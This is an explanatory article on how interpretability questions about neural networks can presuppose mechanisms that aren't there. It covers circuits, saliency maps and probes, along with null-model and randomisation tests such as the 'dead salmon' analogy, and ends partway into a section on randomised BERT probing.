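# Interpretability questions that assume the mechanism they are looking for

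## What an interpretability question takes for granted

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. Engineers write the training procedure, but training sets the network's internal numbers, and nobody decides in advance what those numbers will compute. Interpretability researchers try to find out afterwards, asking which parts of an image led a classifier to its label, where a language model stores a fact, which components carry out a task, or why a model gave one answer and not another.

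Most interpretability questions assume something about how the model works. "Which circuit computes X?" assumes that the network computes X and that some circuit is responsible. "Why did the model decide Y?" assumes that there was a reason of the kind the asker has in mind. These assumptions can be false, and the usual tools seldom reveal this, because they return their best candidate whether or not the assumptions hold. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects reports of nearly every family of interpretability tools producing plausible-looking explanations of untrained networks with random weights.

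### Activations, layers and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. After "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to", the natural next word is "Mary". This example comes from *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024). The task comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied it in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Across 100,000 sentences of this type, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. On average, the right name's logit, the raw score that the model turns into a probability, was 3.56 higher than the wrong name's. A gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

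Inside GPT-2 small, each token becomes a list of 768 numbers, which passes through 12 layers. The numbers at a given layer, for a given input, are the activations. Every layer has attention heads (12 of them here), which move information from one token's position to another, and a block called an MLP, which transforms the information at each position separately. Heads and MLPs do not overwrite what they receive. They add their output to a running total, the residual stream, so that the activations after layer n are

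h(n) = h(0) + the sum, over layers 1 to n, of (attention output + MLP output),

where h(0) stands for the token's initial list of numbers. Because the total is a sum, a researcher can ask what any single component put into it.

A list of 768 numbers is also a point in a space of 768 dimensions, and a direction in that space is a fixed pattern of 768 numbers. Multiplying an activation by the pattern, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives one number that measures how far the activation lies along the direction. Much current work assumes that networks represent concepts as such directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

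### Attribution, probing and intervention

An attribution method scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to an output. For the Mary sentence, it might compute how steeply the logit of "Mary" changes as the numbers representing each word change, then highlight the words with the steepest slopes. This identifies which words matter without explaining what the network does with them.

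A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations. For this task, a researcher could collect the activations at the final word "to" from a few thousand sentences, label each by whether the right answer is the first or second name mentioned, and test how well a simple regression predicts the label on new sentences. If it does well, the information can be decoded from the activations.

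Causal interventions change an activation while the network is running. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) divides them into ablation, which sets the activation to zero or to an average, and patching, which replaces it with its value from a different input. To patch the Mary sentence, a researcher might run the model on "When Mary and John went for a walk, Mary gave an apple to", save one attention head's output, insert it into the original run, and check whether the answer shifts towards "John".

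Interventions also let researchers run part of a network on its own. A circuit is a subset of the components and connections that is supposed to carry out a task. Researchers ablate or patch everything outside the subset and compare what is left with the full model. The closeness of the match is called the circuit's faithfulness. The details of the ablation matter. Wang and colleagues found that setting heads to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output. They instead replaced each head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, which removes the clue about who gave and who received but keeps the grammar.

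### Presuppositions and corrective answers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* explains the vocabulary that philosophers of language use for faulty questions. In 1976, Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel held that a question presupposes a statement if the question can have a true answer only when the statement is true. "Who was the President of the USA in 1978?" presupposes that there was exactly one president that year. "Jimmy Carter was" and "Gerald Ford was" are both direct answers, and anyone who gives either accepts the presupposition, even though the second answer is false. A corrective answer denies the presupposition. For example, "The meeting did not take place" is a corrective answer to "Was there a quorum at the meeting?", and is more informative than yes or no.

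Why-questions presuppose more. For Sylvain Bromberger (1966), "Why is it the case that p?" presupposes p. Bas van Fraassen (1980) added a contrast. On his account, a why-question asks why one thing happened rather than any of a set of alternatives. It presupposes that the thing happened, that none of the alternatives did, and that some relevant fact accounts for the difference. The question does not arise if either of the first two presuppositions is false, and it arises but has no answer if only the third is false. His example is paresis, a late complication of untreated syphilis. Suppose ten people have untreated syphilis, only one of them, John, develops paresis, and paresis strikes such patients at random. Then the question why John developed it and the other nine did not has no answer. But the question why John developed it and two people who never had syphilis did not can be answered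 by saying that John had untreated syphilis.

The same two cases arise in language models. "Why is 'Mary' more probable than 'John' here?" may well have an answer in the network. But chatbots commonly pick each word by a random draw from the model's probabilities, and GPT-2 small gives the right name a probability of only 49% on average. If you run the same prompt twice, the draw may yield "Mary" once and "the" once. The activations are the same both times, so nothing in the network explains the difference. Someone who searches the activations for the reason will still find heads that raise the logit of "Mary".

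### Four assumptions in one question

The question "Which circuit computes X?" presupposes at least that the model computes X (existence), that a limited part of the model does so (localisation), that only one account of the computation fits (uniqueness), and that the behaviour depends on that computation (use). Any one of these can be false even when the others seem true.

To see how the existence assumption can fail, let X be "finding the name that occurs only once", and imagine a model that repeats the first name in the sentence. It completes the Mary sentence correctly. If every test sentence puts the recipient first, the model gets them all right, and ablating the heads that copy the first name ruins its performance. A researcher may then label those heads the circuit for finding the unrepeated name, even though the model never does this. The sentence "When John and Mary went for a walk,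 John gave an apple to" would reveal the mistake, because the model would answer "John" instead of "Mary".

Localisation fails when many components each contribute a little. Suppose each of the 144 attention heads in a model shaped like GPT-2 small made the answer "Mary" slightly more likely. A search for the ten most important heads would still return ten heads, but they would matter hardly more than the next ten, and the smallest part of the model that could produce the answer alone would be most of the network.

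*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which uniqueness fails. A network takes an input that is 0 or 1, copies it into two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. The output always equals the input. If B is set to 0, the output still equals the input, so A is a perfectly faithful circuit by this test. So is B, and so are both together. Preferring the smallest circuit does not settle the choice, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged. A different intervention does distinguish the circuits. If A is set to 1 while the input is 0, the full network outputs 1, but the account on which B does everything predicts 0. Only the circuit containing both nodes passes all such tests. The right intervention is obvious in this toy network but hard to find in a large one, where redundant routes may come into play only in some contexts.

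The assumption that a model uses a piece of information fails when the information is present in the activations but doesn't affect the behaviour in question. A probe may well detect, at the word "to", that the gift is a fruit. If the answer is still "Mary" after swapping in the corresponding activations from a sentence about a hammer, the model doesn't use this information to choose the name, however accurate the probe is.

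Evidence for one of the four is easily mistaken for evidence for another. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) criticise questions like "Is this the honesty feature?" for leaving their target implicit. Their example is refusal, where a chat model declines a harmful request. A probe that predicts refusal from a layer shows that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. An intervention that switches refusal on or off shows an effect under the conditions tested. This is evidence of use, but it does not establish that the intervention acts on the only refusal mechanism, or that the effect will carry over to new ways of tricking the model. Barez and colleagues likewise point out that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusal may be one of several structures that could do so.

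### Why a method returns its best candidate

In principle a researcher could discover any of these failures and give the corrective answer: there is no such circuit. The method itself usually cannot. Write E for the class of explanations that a method allows (all subsets of attention heads, say, or all linear probes on layer 6) and L(e) for the error of an explanation e. For circuits on the Mary task, L(e) could be the average gap between the full model's logit difference and the circuit's. The method then returns

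ê = the member of E with the smallest L(e).

Some member of E always has the smallest error, or ties for it, however large that error is. This would be true even if the network were replaced by noise, because E does not include "none of these." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an everyday counterpart in the question "Does Jones live in Italy, in Spain, or in Germany?" Someone who must pick the nearest country on the list will answer "Spain" if Jones lives in Lisbon.

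Large classes of candidates make matters worse, because the best of many bad candidates can look good. A model with 144 heads has 2 to the power 144 subsets of heads, roughly 2 followed by 43 zeros. A linear probe on 768 numbers, with an adjustable offset, can split up to 769 examples into any two groups, barring unlucky alignments among the points. If we label 700 sentences by tossing a coin, there is a probe on their activations that gets every label right, even though the labels have nothing to do with the sentences. Its accuracy drops to about half on new sentences, so a probe's score on its own training data is not trustworthy.

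The answer "none" therefore has to come from outside the search, and there are two ways to add it. The first is to set a threshold and accept ê only if L(ê) is below it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the smallest achievable error the residual risk and asks researchers to report it, since a high value means that no explanation in the class fits well. But a threshold needs a justification. If a circuit recovers 80% of a model's logit difference, it is hard to know whether that is a good result without knowing what the same kind of search would recover from a model that lacks the mechanism. The second way is to run that comparison.

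### The dead salmon

Neuroscience has a famous example of a threshold that failed. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to determine what emotion each person was feeling.

They then analysed the scan as they would a human one. The software divides the volume into small cubes called voxels and tests whether each voxel's signal differs between the periods with photographs and the periods of rest. A voxel counted as active if a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times and the voxel belonged to a cluster of at least three. Of the 8,064 voxels, 16 passed, including an 81-cubic-millimetre cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

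The threshold of one in a thousand is strict for a single voxel, but across 8,064 voxels it lets through about eight false positives on average by chance. Requiring a cluster of active voxels does not help much, since neighbouring voxels have similar values, partly because standard processing blurs the image, and false positives therefore tend to occur together. Bennett and colleagues repeated the analysis with two standard corrections for the number of tests, one limiting the expected share of false discoveries and the other the chance of even one. No active voxels remained, even when they loosened both limits to 25%.

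Statisticians already knew all of this, and the major software packages already included the corrections. In the full paper, published later under the same title, Bennett and colleagues counted how often researchers used them. Of 260 brain-imaging studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008, 193 used the corrections, compared with 9 of 42 at one conference poster session.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the name "dead salmon" for a full analysis that returns an explanation even though the system is known to contain no relevant mechanism. The original salmon's scan contained only noise, so correcting for the number of tests was enough to remove the false result. Unlike that scan, a network with random weights carries real information about its input. It scrambles the input but passes much of the information along, and a probe on a random-weight version of the language model BERT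 can beat guessing by a wide margin. Correcting for the number of tests will not remove this effect, because it is real. But no learned computation produces it, so guessing is the wrong baseline for the probe.

### Null models and the Monte Carlo test

A better comparison is a null model, a system built to lack the mechanism in question but otherwise be as similar to the real one as possible. Such systems are hard to obtain in neuroscience, but in machine learning anyone with the weights can easily make as many as they like. The most common null model is the same network with its weights randomised.

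The test runs as follows. Apply the method to the real model and record how well its explanation scores, by probe accuracy, circuit faithfulness or whatever measure fits. Make B null models, apply the identical method to each, including any search or tuning, and record those scores too. Then compute

p = (1 + number of null runs scoring at least as high as the real model) / (B + 1).

Suppose B = 20 and two of the null models score at least as high as the real one. Then p = 3/21, or about 0.14, so the explanation's score on the real model is not unusual. If none scores that high, p = 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the customary 0.05 and is the smallest value possible with 20 null models. With 100, the smallest possible value is about 0.0099.

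The added 1 counts the real model itself. If the real model had no more of the mechanism than the null models, its score would be equally likely to land at any rank among the B + 1. It would then come first with probability 1/(B + 1), and p would fall at or below 0.05 at most 5% of the time, whatever the number of null models. Without the 1, a real model that outscored every null model would get p = 0, even if there were only 20 of them, which is too few to rule out luck. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found this mistake often in genomics, where it made published p-values too small by about one over the number of permutations.

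The null model determines what a low p-value rules out. Randomising all the weights tests whether training contributed anything to the result. Randomising a single block tests this for that block alone, and shuffling a probe's labels tests whether the probe could have fitted anything. Shi and colleagues test localisation. They leave the model unchanged, draw 100 random circuits from it, and test whether the proposed circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of circuits drawn that way. A low p-value doesn't measure fit, because a circuit can be more faithful than every random circuit and still miss most of what the model does, so a paper should report L(ê) as well.

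Some researchers will think testing against null models is excessive. If a direction reliably makes a model refuse, an engineer may not care whether it is the true mechanism. That seems fair, but a score on a practical benchmark can mislead in the same way if nobody has checked what a random direction would achieve. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses. It also argues that the computation required is a weak excuse for skipping these tests, because several null models need no retraining and at most one pass through the network.

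This test does not check the assumption of uniqueness. In the network with two copies of its input, A alone reproduces the output perfectly, and so does B alone. Both would do equally well against randomised networks, so a researcher who tested only A would get a low p-value and no sign that B existed.

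## Saliency maps: which parts of the input decided the output

A saliency map is an attribution drawn as a picture. When a classifier labels a photograph "junco" (a small bird), the map scores each pixel, and the bright pixels are supposed to be the ones that produced the label. Asking which parts of the input decided the output assumes that a limited part of the image did so, and that the decision divides into separate contributions, one per pixel.

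### How the methods assign credit

S(x) is the logit of the chosen label on an input x. The simplest map scores pixel i by the gradient ∂S/∂x_i, the rate at which the logit changes with that pixel. Gradients have a known weakness called saturation. If the evidence for a bird is so strong that the logit has levelled off, the gradient is close to zero even for the pixels that supplied the evidence.

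Guided Backpropagation changes the gradient as it passes backwards through the network from output to input. Many image classifiers use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Guided Backpropagation also replaces negative gradients with zero at every ReLU. The maps look cleaner, but they no longer show the gradient of the logit.

Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, whose activations form a set of coarse grids A^k, each laid out like the image. It averages the logit's gradient over each grid to get a weight α_k, adds up the weighted grids, and keeps the positive part, ReLU(Σ α_k A^k). This gives a blurry heatmap, which Guided Grad-CAM multiplies by the Guided Backpropagation map to recover fine detail.

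Integrated Gradients needs a second input, the baseline x', which stands for the absence of information and is often a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and accumulates the gradient along the way:

IG_i = (x_i − x'_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x' + α(x − x'))/∂x_i dα.

The path includes the stretch before the logit levelled off, so saturation does less harm.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. To compute them for a model, one starts at the baseline, switches the inputs to their real values one at a time, and records how much the output changes at each switch. An input's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. SHAP, a popular method, estimates such averages, using values from training examples for absent inputs.

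### Scores that have to add up

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are both complete, which means that the scores sum to the change in output:

Σ φ_i = f(x) − f(x').

Completeness holds for Shapley values because the changes along any one order add up to the total. It also means that the method distributes the whole change among the inputs even if no single input decided it.

Suppose a network has two inputs that can each be 0 or 1, with baseline (0,0) and real input (1,1). If the network computes AND, it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. The first input to switch changes nothing, and the second raises the output from 0 to 1. Each input switches second in one of the two orders, so each scores 1/2. If the network computes XOR instead, it outputs 1 only when exactly one input is 1. The first switch raises the output to 1, and the second lowers it back to 0. Each input gets +1 in one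 order and −1 in the other, so both score 0, even though changing either one at (1,1) would flip the output.

Each input to OR, which outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, also gets a score of 1/2, because whichever input switches first gets all the credit. A user who sees two scores of 1/2 can't tell whether the network needs both inputs or only one. If you remove one input, the AND network's output falls to 0 and the OR network's stays at 1.

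Integrated Gradients gives the same answers for smooth versions of these functions. At the point (α, α) on the diagonal from (0,0) to (1,1), the slope of x₁x₂ in either input is α, which integrates to 1/2. The slope of x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, the smooth XOR, is 1 − 2α, which integrates to 0. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) describes one of the method's founding axioms as requiring a non-zero score for a feature if changing only that feature changes the prediction. The axiom doesn't apply to XOR here because both inputs differ from the baseline.

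A score for the pair, f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0), does separate the three cases. It is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and −2 for XOR. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, argue for such second-order scores after testing saliency methods on networks trained on logic-gate data. No method captured all the information needed for classification in every scenario, and many gave scores above zero to inputs that had no bearing on the output.

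### The baseline is part of the question

If the baseline in the XOR example is (1,0) instead of (0,0), only the second input changes, the output falls from 1 to 0, and the second input gets the whole −1. Both sets of scores are correct, but they answer different contrastive questions, in van Fraassen's sense. One is why the output is what it is rather than what it would have been at (0,0), and the other makes the same comparison with (1,0). *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts an explicit baseline as a possible advantage of a method, since it makes the question clear, but warns that an average baseline may describe a state that never occurs.

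A black image is an awkward baseline for Integrated Gradients. The method multiplies each pixel's averaged gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, x_i − x'_i, so a black pixel scores zero however much the classifier relies on it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that the path from a zero baseline starts among inputs unlike any in the training data, where training did not constrain the gradients.

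The choice of baseline can greatly affect the results. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) rated maps for 500 ImageNet photographs by DiffID, where higher is better. Ordinary Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with an average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. Scores for a new variant that follows a different path varied much less, from 0.314 to 0.345.

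Another response is to average over many baselines. *FRInGe* (2026) describes Expected Gradients, which does this with baselines drawn from a reference distribution, usually the data. Averaging makes the scores more stable, but a single score per input still can't show whether the inputs interact. For XOR at (1,1), averaging over all four possible baselines gives each input a score of −1/4. A linear model with a weight of −1/2 on each input gets the same scores, even though its inputs don't interact.

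Tests of attribution methods can also depend on the choice of baseline. The deletion metric replaces pixels with a baseline, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and measures how fast the logit falls. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) shows that the baseline determines which method scores best even for a linear model, f(x) = w·x + b. Setting pixel i to zero lowers the output by w_i x_i, so methods that rank pixels by gradient times input do best. Adding random noise to the pixel changes the output in proportion to w_i alone, so the plain gradient does best. On a ResNet50 classifier, the ranking of more than 15 methods also depended heavily on the baseline. None of the existing baselines both removed the information and kept the images close to the training data.

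### The randomisation tests of 2018

In 2018, researchers mostly judged saliency maps by eye. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed comparing them with maps from null models, because a map that explains what a network learned should change when that learning is removed.

In their first test, they randomised the network's weights one layer after another, from the output down to the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They also randomised single layers while leaving the rest unchanged. In the second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it got more than 95% of them right, which it could do only by memorising them. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

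Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3, a large classifier of ImageNet photographs, and two small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). They measured similarity by the rank correlation of the pixel scores, with and without their signs. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch, and a comparison of edge directions.

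The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when every weight in the network was random. For a network trained on shuffled labels, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence.

The outline of a junco stayed visible in maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input after many blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized. The rank correlation with the original maps stayed high when signs were ignored, but with signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods multiply the gradient by the input, so the bird's shape shows even when the gradient is noise.

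The maps that failed resembled the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp transitions without a trained model. Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance with a tiny network that slides one 3-by-3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights applied to that pixel at positions where the ReLU is on. In a uniform area, the same ReLUs are on around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern of active ReLUs changes, and so does the gradient. The gradient map will therefore trace the outline of the bird even if the filter is random, and the outline is the part of the image most people expect a bird classifier to use.

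### Objections to the randomisation tests

A map can also stay the same because the correct map is the same for a trained network and a random one. An MNIST image contains one digit on an empty background, so both networks may respond mainly to the digit. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed tasks without this problem. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digit images and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object. Its maps clearly differed from those of a random network, and so did the plain gradient's. Guided Backpropagation's failure in 2018 was therefore partly due to the choice of images.

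Binder, Weber and colleagues found a fault in the scoring (*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, 2022). SSIM depends on the covariance between the two maps, which is zero on average if both are independent noise. A method that ignored the network and produced new noise each time would therefore get close to the best possible score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may partly explain their good scores.

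Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should partly survive when only some of the network's weights are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it. In networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, resetting one layer may barely alter the output. When Binder and colleagues reset a late layer of ResNet-34, the new logits were still strongly correlated with the old ones. Yona and Greenfeld's argument, unlike this one, covers the case where all the weights are random, in which Guided Backpropagation also failed.

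Binder and colleagues ran an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet images, replacing the highest-scoring regions with blurred patches. Guided Backpropagation predicted the drop in the network's output much better than the gradient or Integrated Gradients did, which reverses the 2018 ranking. Picard and colleagues found that such rankings depend on what replaces the regions, so the reversal supports the view that the occlusion test and the 2018 test measure different things more than it supports Guided Backpropagation as the best method.

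Neither critique disputes that a map cannot explain a network if it stays the same when the network changes. Binder and colleagues would keep the randomisation test as a yes-or-no check and stop using it to rank methods that pass. Researchers still sometimes draw stronger conclusions from it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that a new classifier's maps changed a great deal under randomisation. It takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but maps of random noise would have changed just as much.

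### An impossibility theorem

Many people use attributions to predict what would happen if an input changed, such as whether a higher income would help a rejected loan applicant. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that methods that are complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can do no better than guessing at such questions. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score is the one its own function would get alone.

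A model with one input shows why. Completeness forces the score to be f(x) − f(x'), whatever the model does near x. Let the baseline be 0 and the applicant's value be 1, and compare two models:

- f(t) = t, which rises steadily;
- f(t) = 4t up to t = 0.5 and 3 − 2t after that, which rises to 2 and then falls.

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the applicant's value, so both give a score of 1. Yet a small increase in that value helps the applicant under the first model and hurts under the second. By linearity, the same problem arises in a model with many features if it ignores all but one of them.

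The general theorem covers any two ways that a model might behave when one feature varies within a chosen range around x. Suppose a user has a rule for telling the two apart from the attribution alone. Let its sensitivity be the lowest probability, over all models with the second behaviour, that the rule detects it. Let its specificity be the lowest probability, over all models with the first behaviour, that the rule raises no false alarm. Then

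specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A rule that detects every falling model at least 90% of the time must therefore raise a false alarm on some rising model at least 90% of the time, which is no better than guessing "falling" at random 90% of the time.

The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously in a range around its current value, and some of the baseline must lie outside that range. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with a piecewise linear continuation outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition, but linear models don't, and most attribution methods work on linear models.

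To test whether this problem arises in trained networks and not only in the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and compared the outputs with predictions based on the attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image result is weaker evidence against saliency maps than it looks, because the features were single pixels and people usually read maps by region.

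Some questions can still be answered. For small enough changes, the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature. For larger changes, a user can change the input and run the model again. If the output can't change too abruptly, any sizeable effect extends over a range of inputs, and enough random queries will detect it. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for ten features, about 20,000 queries detect a 1% change in output over a 5% change in the features more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this approach is practical only for specific questions about a few features.

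### Testing whether a feature matters

Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, turn such queries into a statistical test that can return an empty list. They replace part of the input with a plausible alternative, such as background filled in by an image generator, and test whether the original output was unusually high compared with the outputs after replacement. In a photograph of two impalas, LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour near the input, picked out the left one. But replacing that impala only lowered the probability of "impala" from 90.4% to 89.8%, while replacing the right one lowered it to 30.7%.

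Their first procedure draws many replacements for each feature and computes a p-value with the same added 1 as in the Monte Carlo test. It then corrects for the number of features to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported features that don't matter.

The second procedure needs only one replacement per feature. Let z_i be the output before replacing feature i minus the output afterwards. If the feature doesn't matter, z_i is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of large negative values estimates how many of the large positive ones are false. The procedure looks for the smallest threshold z* such that

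(1 + number of features with z_i ≤ −z*) / (number with z_i ≥ z*) ≤ α,

where α is the permitted false discovery rate, and reports the features with z_i ≥ z*. If no threshold qualifies, it reports nothing. At α = 0.2, at least five features must pass together for it to report any.

On 50 ImageNet photographs, this procedure selected 72 of 222 hand-drawn patches at α = 0.2. On 1,000 film reviews, it selected about 4% of the words at α = 0.15, often ones like "terrible" and "wonderful".

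The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these thresholds suggest. It holds in full only if the features are independent. For several images with up to N patches each, the bound on the false discovery rate rises to N times the target α. With 222 patches in 50 images, at least one image has five or more, so at a 20% target the bound is at least 100% and guarantees nothing. Simulations with known answers are better evidence, because the false discovery rate stayed below the target in all cases but one, where it was 21.2%.

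In the same simulations, the first procedure found none of the important features of a model with abrupt thresholds and correlated inputs. An empty list can therefore mean that the test was too weak, or that the features are redundant, as with OR at (1,1). Testing both inputs together would show that they matter. Poor replacements cause the opposite error. The procedure selected a patch of empty sky beside an airship because the generator had filled it with something unrealistic.

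If someone picks the brightest region of a saliency map and then tests it, an ordinary p-value will be too small because the region was chosen for standing out. *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (2025) corrects for this by including the selection in the p-value calculation. In its examples without a real signal, ordinary p-values were misleadingly small, but the corrected ones were not. The correction is guaranteed only if the data follow a particular statistical model, and some of the checks used real datasets modified to fit that model better.

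*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests a test against randomised networks that avoids the flaw in SSIM. The test scores a map by how well it correlates with the measured effects of changing the inputs, so pure noise scores about zero. But a random network also responds to its inputs, and a good attribution method should predict those responses too. A high score on random networks would therefore show only that an accurate map is not evidence that the network has learned anything, and would not count against the method.

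## Probes: whether a network encodes a property

A probe is a model trained to predict a property from a network's activations. Researchers have trained probes to predict properties such as parts of speech, the sentiment of film reviews and the coordinates of cities, and they often take a high score as evidence that the network encodes the property. This assumes that the score reflects something the network computed, but a probe can also score well because the property is easy to predict from the input, or because the probe has enough capacity to learn the task itself.

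### How a linear probe works

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used probes to look for geography in Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They ran the names of places through the model and saved the activations at the last token of each name. With n places and activations of d numbers, each layer yields a table A with n rows and d columns. A second table, Y, lists the latitude and longitude of every place. The probe is a table of weights, W, that turns activations into predicted coordinates, AW. Ridge regression picks the weights that minimise

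‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

The first term is the total squared error. The second penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in its training examples, and the researcher tunes λ to balance the two. The probe then predicts the coordinates of new places. Its score is usually R², 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the true coordinates. A probe that always predicts the average location scores about 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

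To predict categories such as noun and verb, a linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activations per category and converts the sums into probabilities. Some researchers instead use a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with hidden units between the activations and the prediction. An MLP can detect properties that no weighted sum would reveal.

The network computes its activations from the input sentence, so they contain no more information about parts of speech than the sentence does, even when a probe scores highly. The network can, however, rearrange that information so that a simple probe can read it. A useful baseline therefore shows how well the probe would do without the rearrangement.

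### Probes that learn the task themselves

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang measured how much a probe can learn on its own. Their main example was tagging English words with one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always count as a past-tense verb. Grammar doesn't help with this control task, so a probe can only recognise each word and memorise its tag.

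Testing on new sentences doesn't expose this kind of memorisation, because most of the words in them also occur in the training sentences. Hewitt and Liang therefore proposed reporting a probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They trained probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, with these results (in per cent):

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
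|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on real tags, and it learned random tags almost as well as real ones. Its 97.3% is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking it to 10 hidden units barely lowered its accuracy on real tags and made it much more selective. Dropout, the most popular way of limiting probes at the time, did not reliably help. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the large MLP did better with random answers (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%).

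Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best model for the task simply memorises each word's tag. Selectivity therefore also depends on how easily a probe can identify the word from the activations. The same linear probe had a selectivity of 26.0 on ELMo's first layer and 31.4 on its second, which is further removed from the individual words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a related problem with a probe that works by prompting the model. The probe got 74.48% of the random tags right, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. It was the worst probe in the study by selectivity, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

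*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits that describe the probe. A long list of memorised words takes many bits to describe, so this measure penalises memorisation without a separate control task.

Random tags for words are also the wrong control if a probe can exploit something other than words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position.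 All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control. Their AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, was higher by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

High selectivity suggests that a probe did more than memorise. Barez and colleagues take it as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property, but it doesn't show where the structure came from. Hewitt and Liang also ran ELMo's word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words before context is added, through untrained layers. The linear probe scored 96.3% on the result, with a selectivity of 20.6. Because the layers were untrained, the probe must have drawn on what the embeddings already contained.

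### Randomised BERT and Pythia

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes three probing experiments that use a Monte Carlo test, each with 100 randomised networks as null models.

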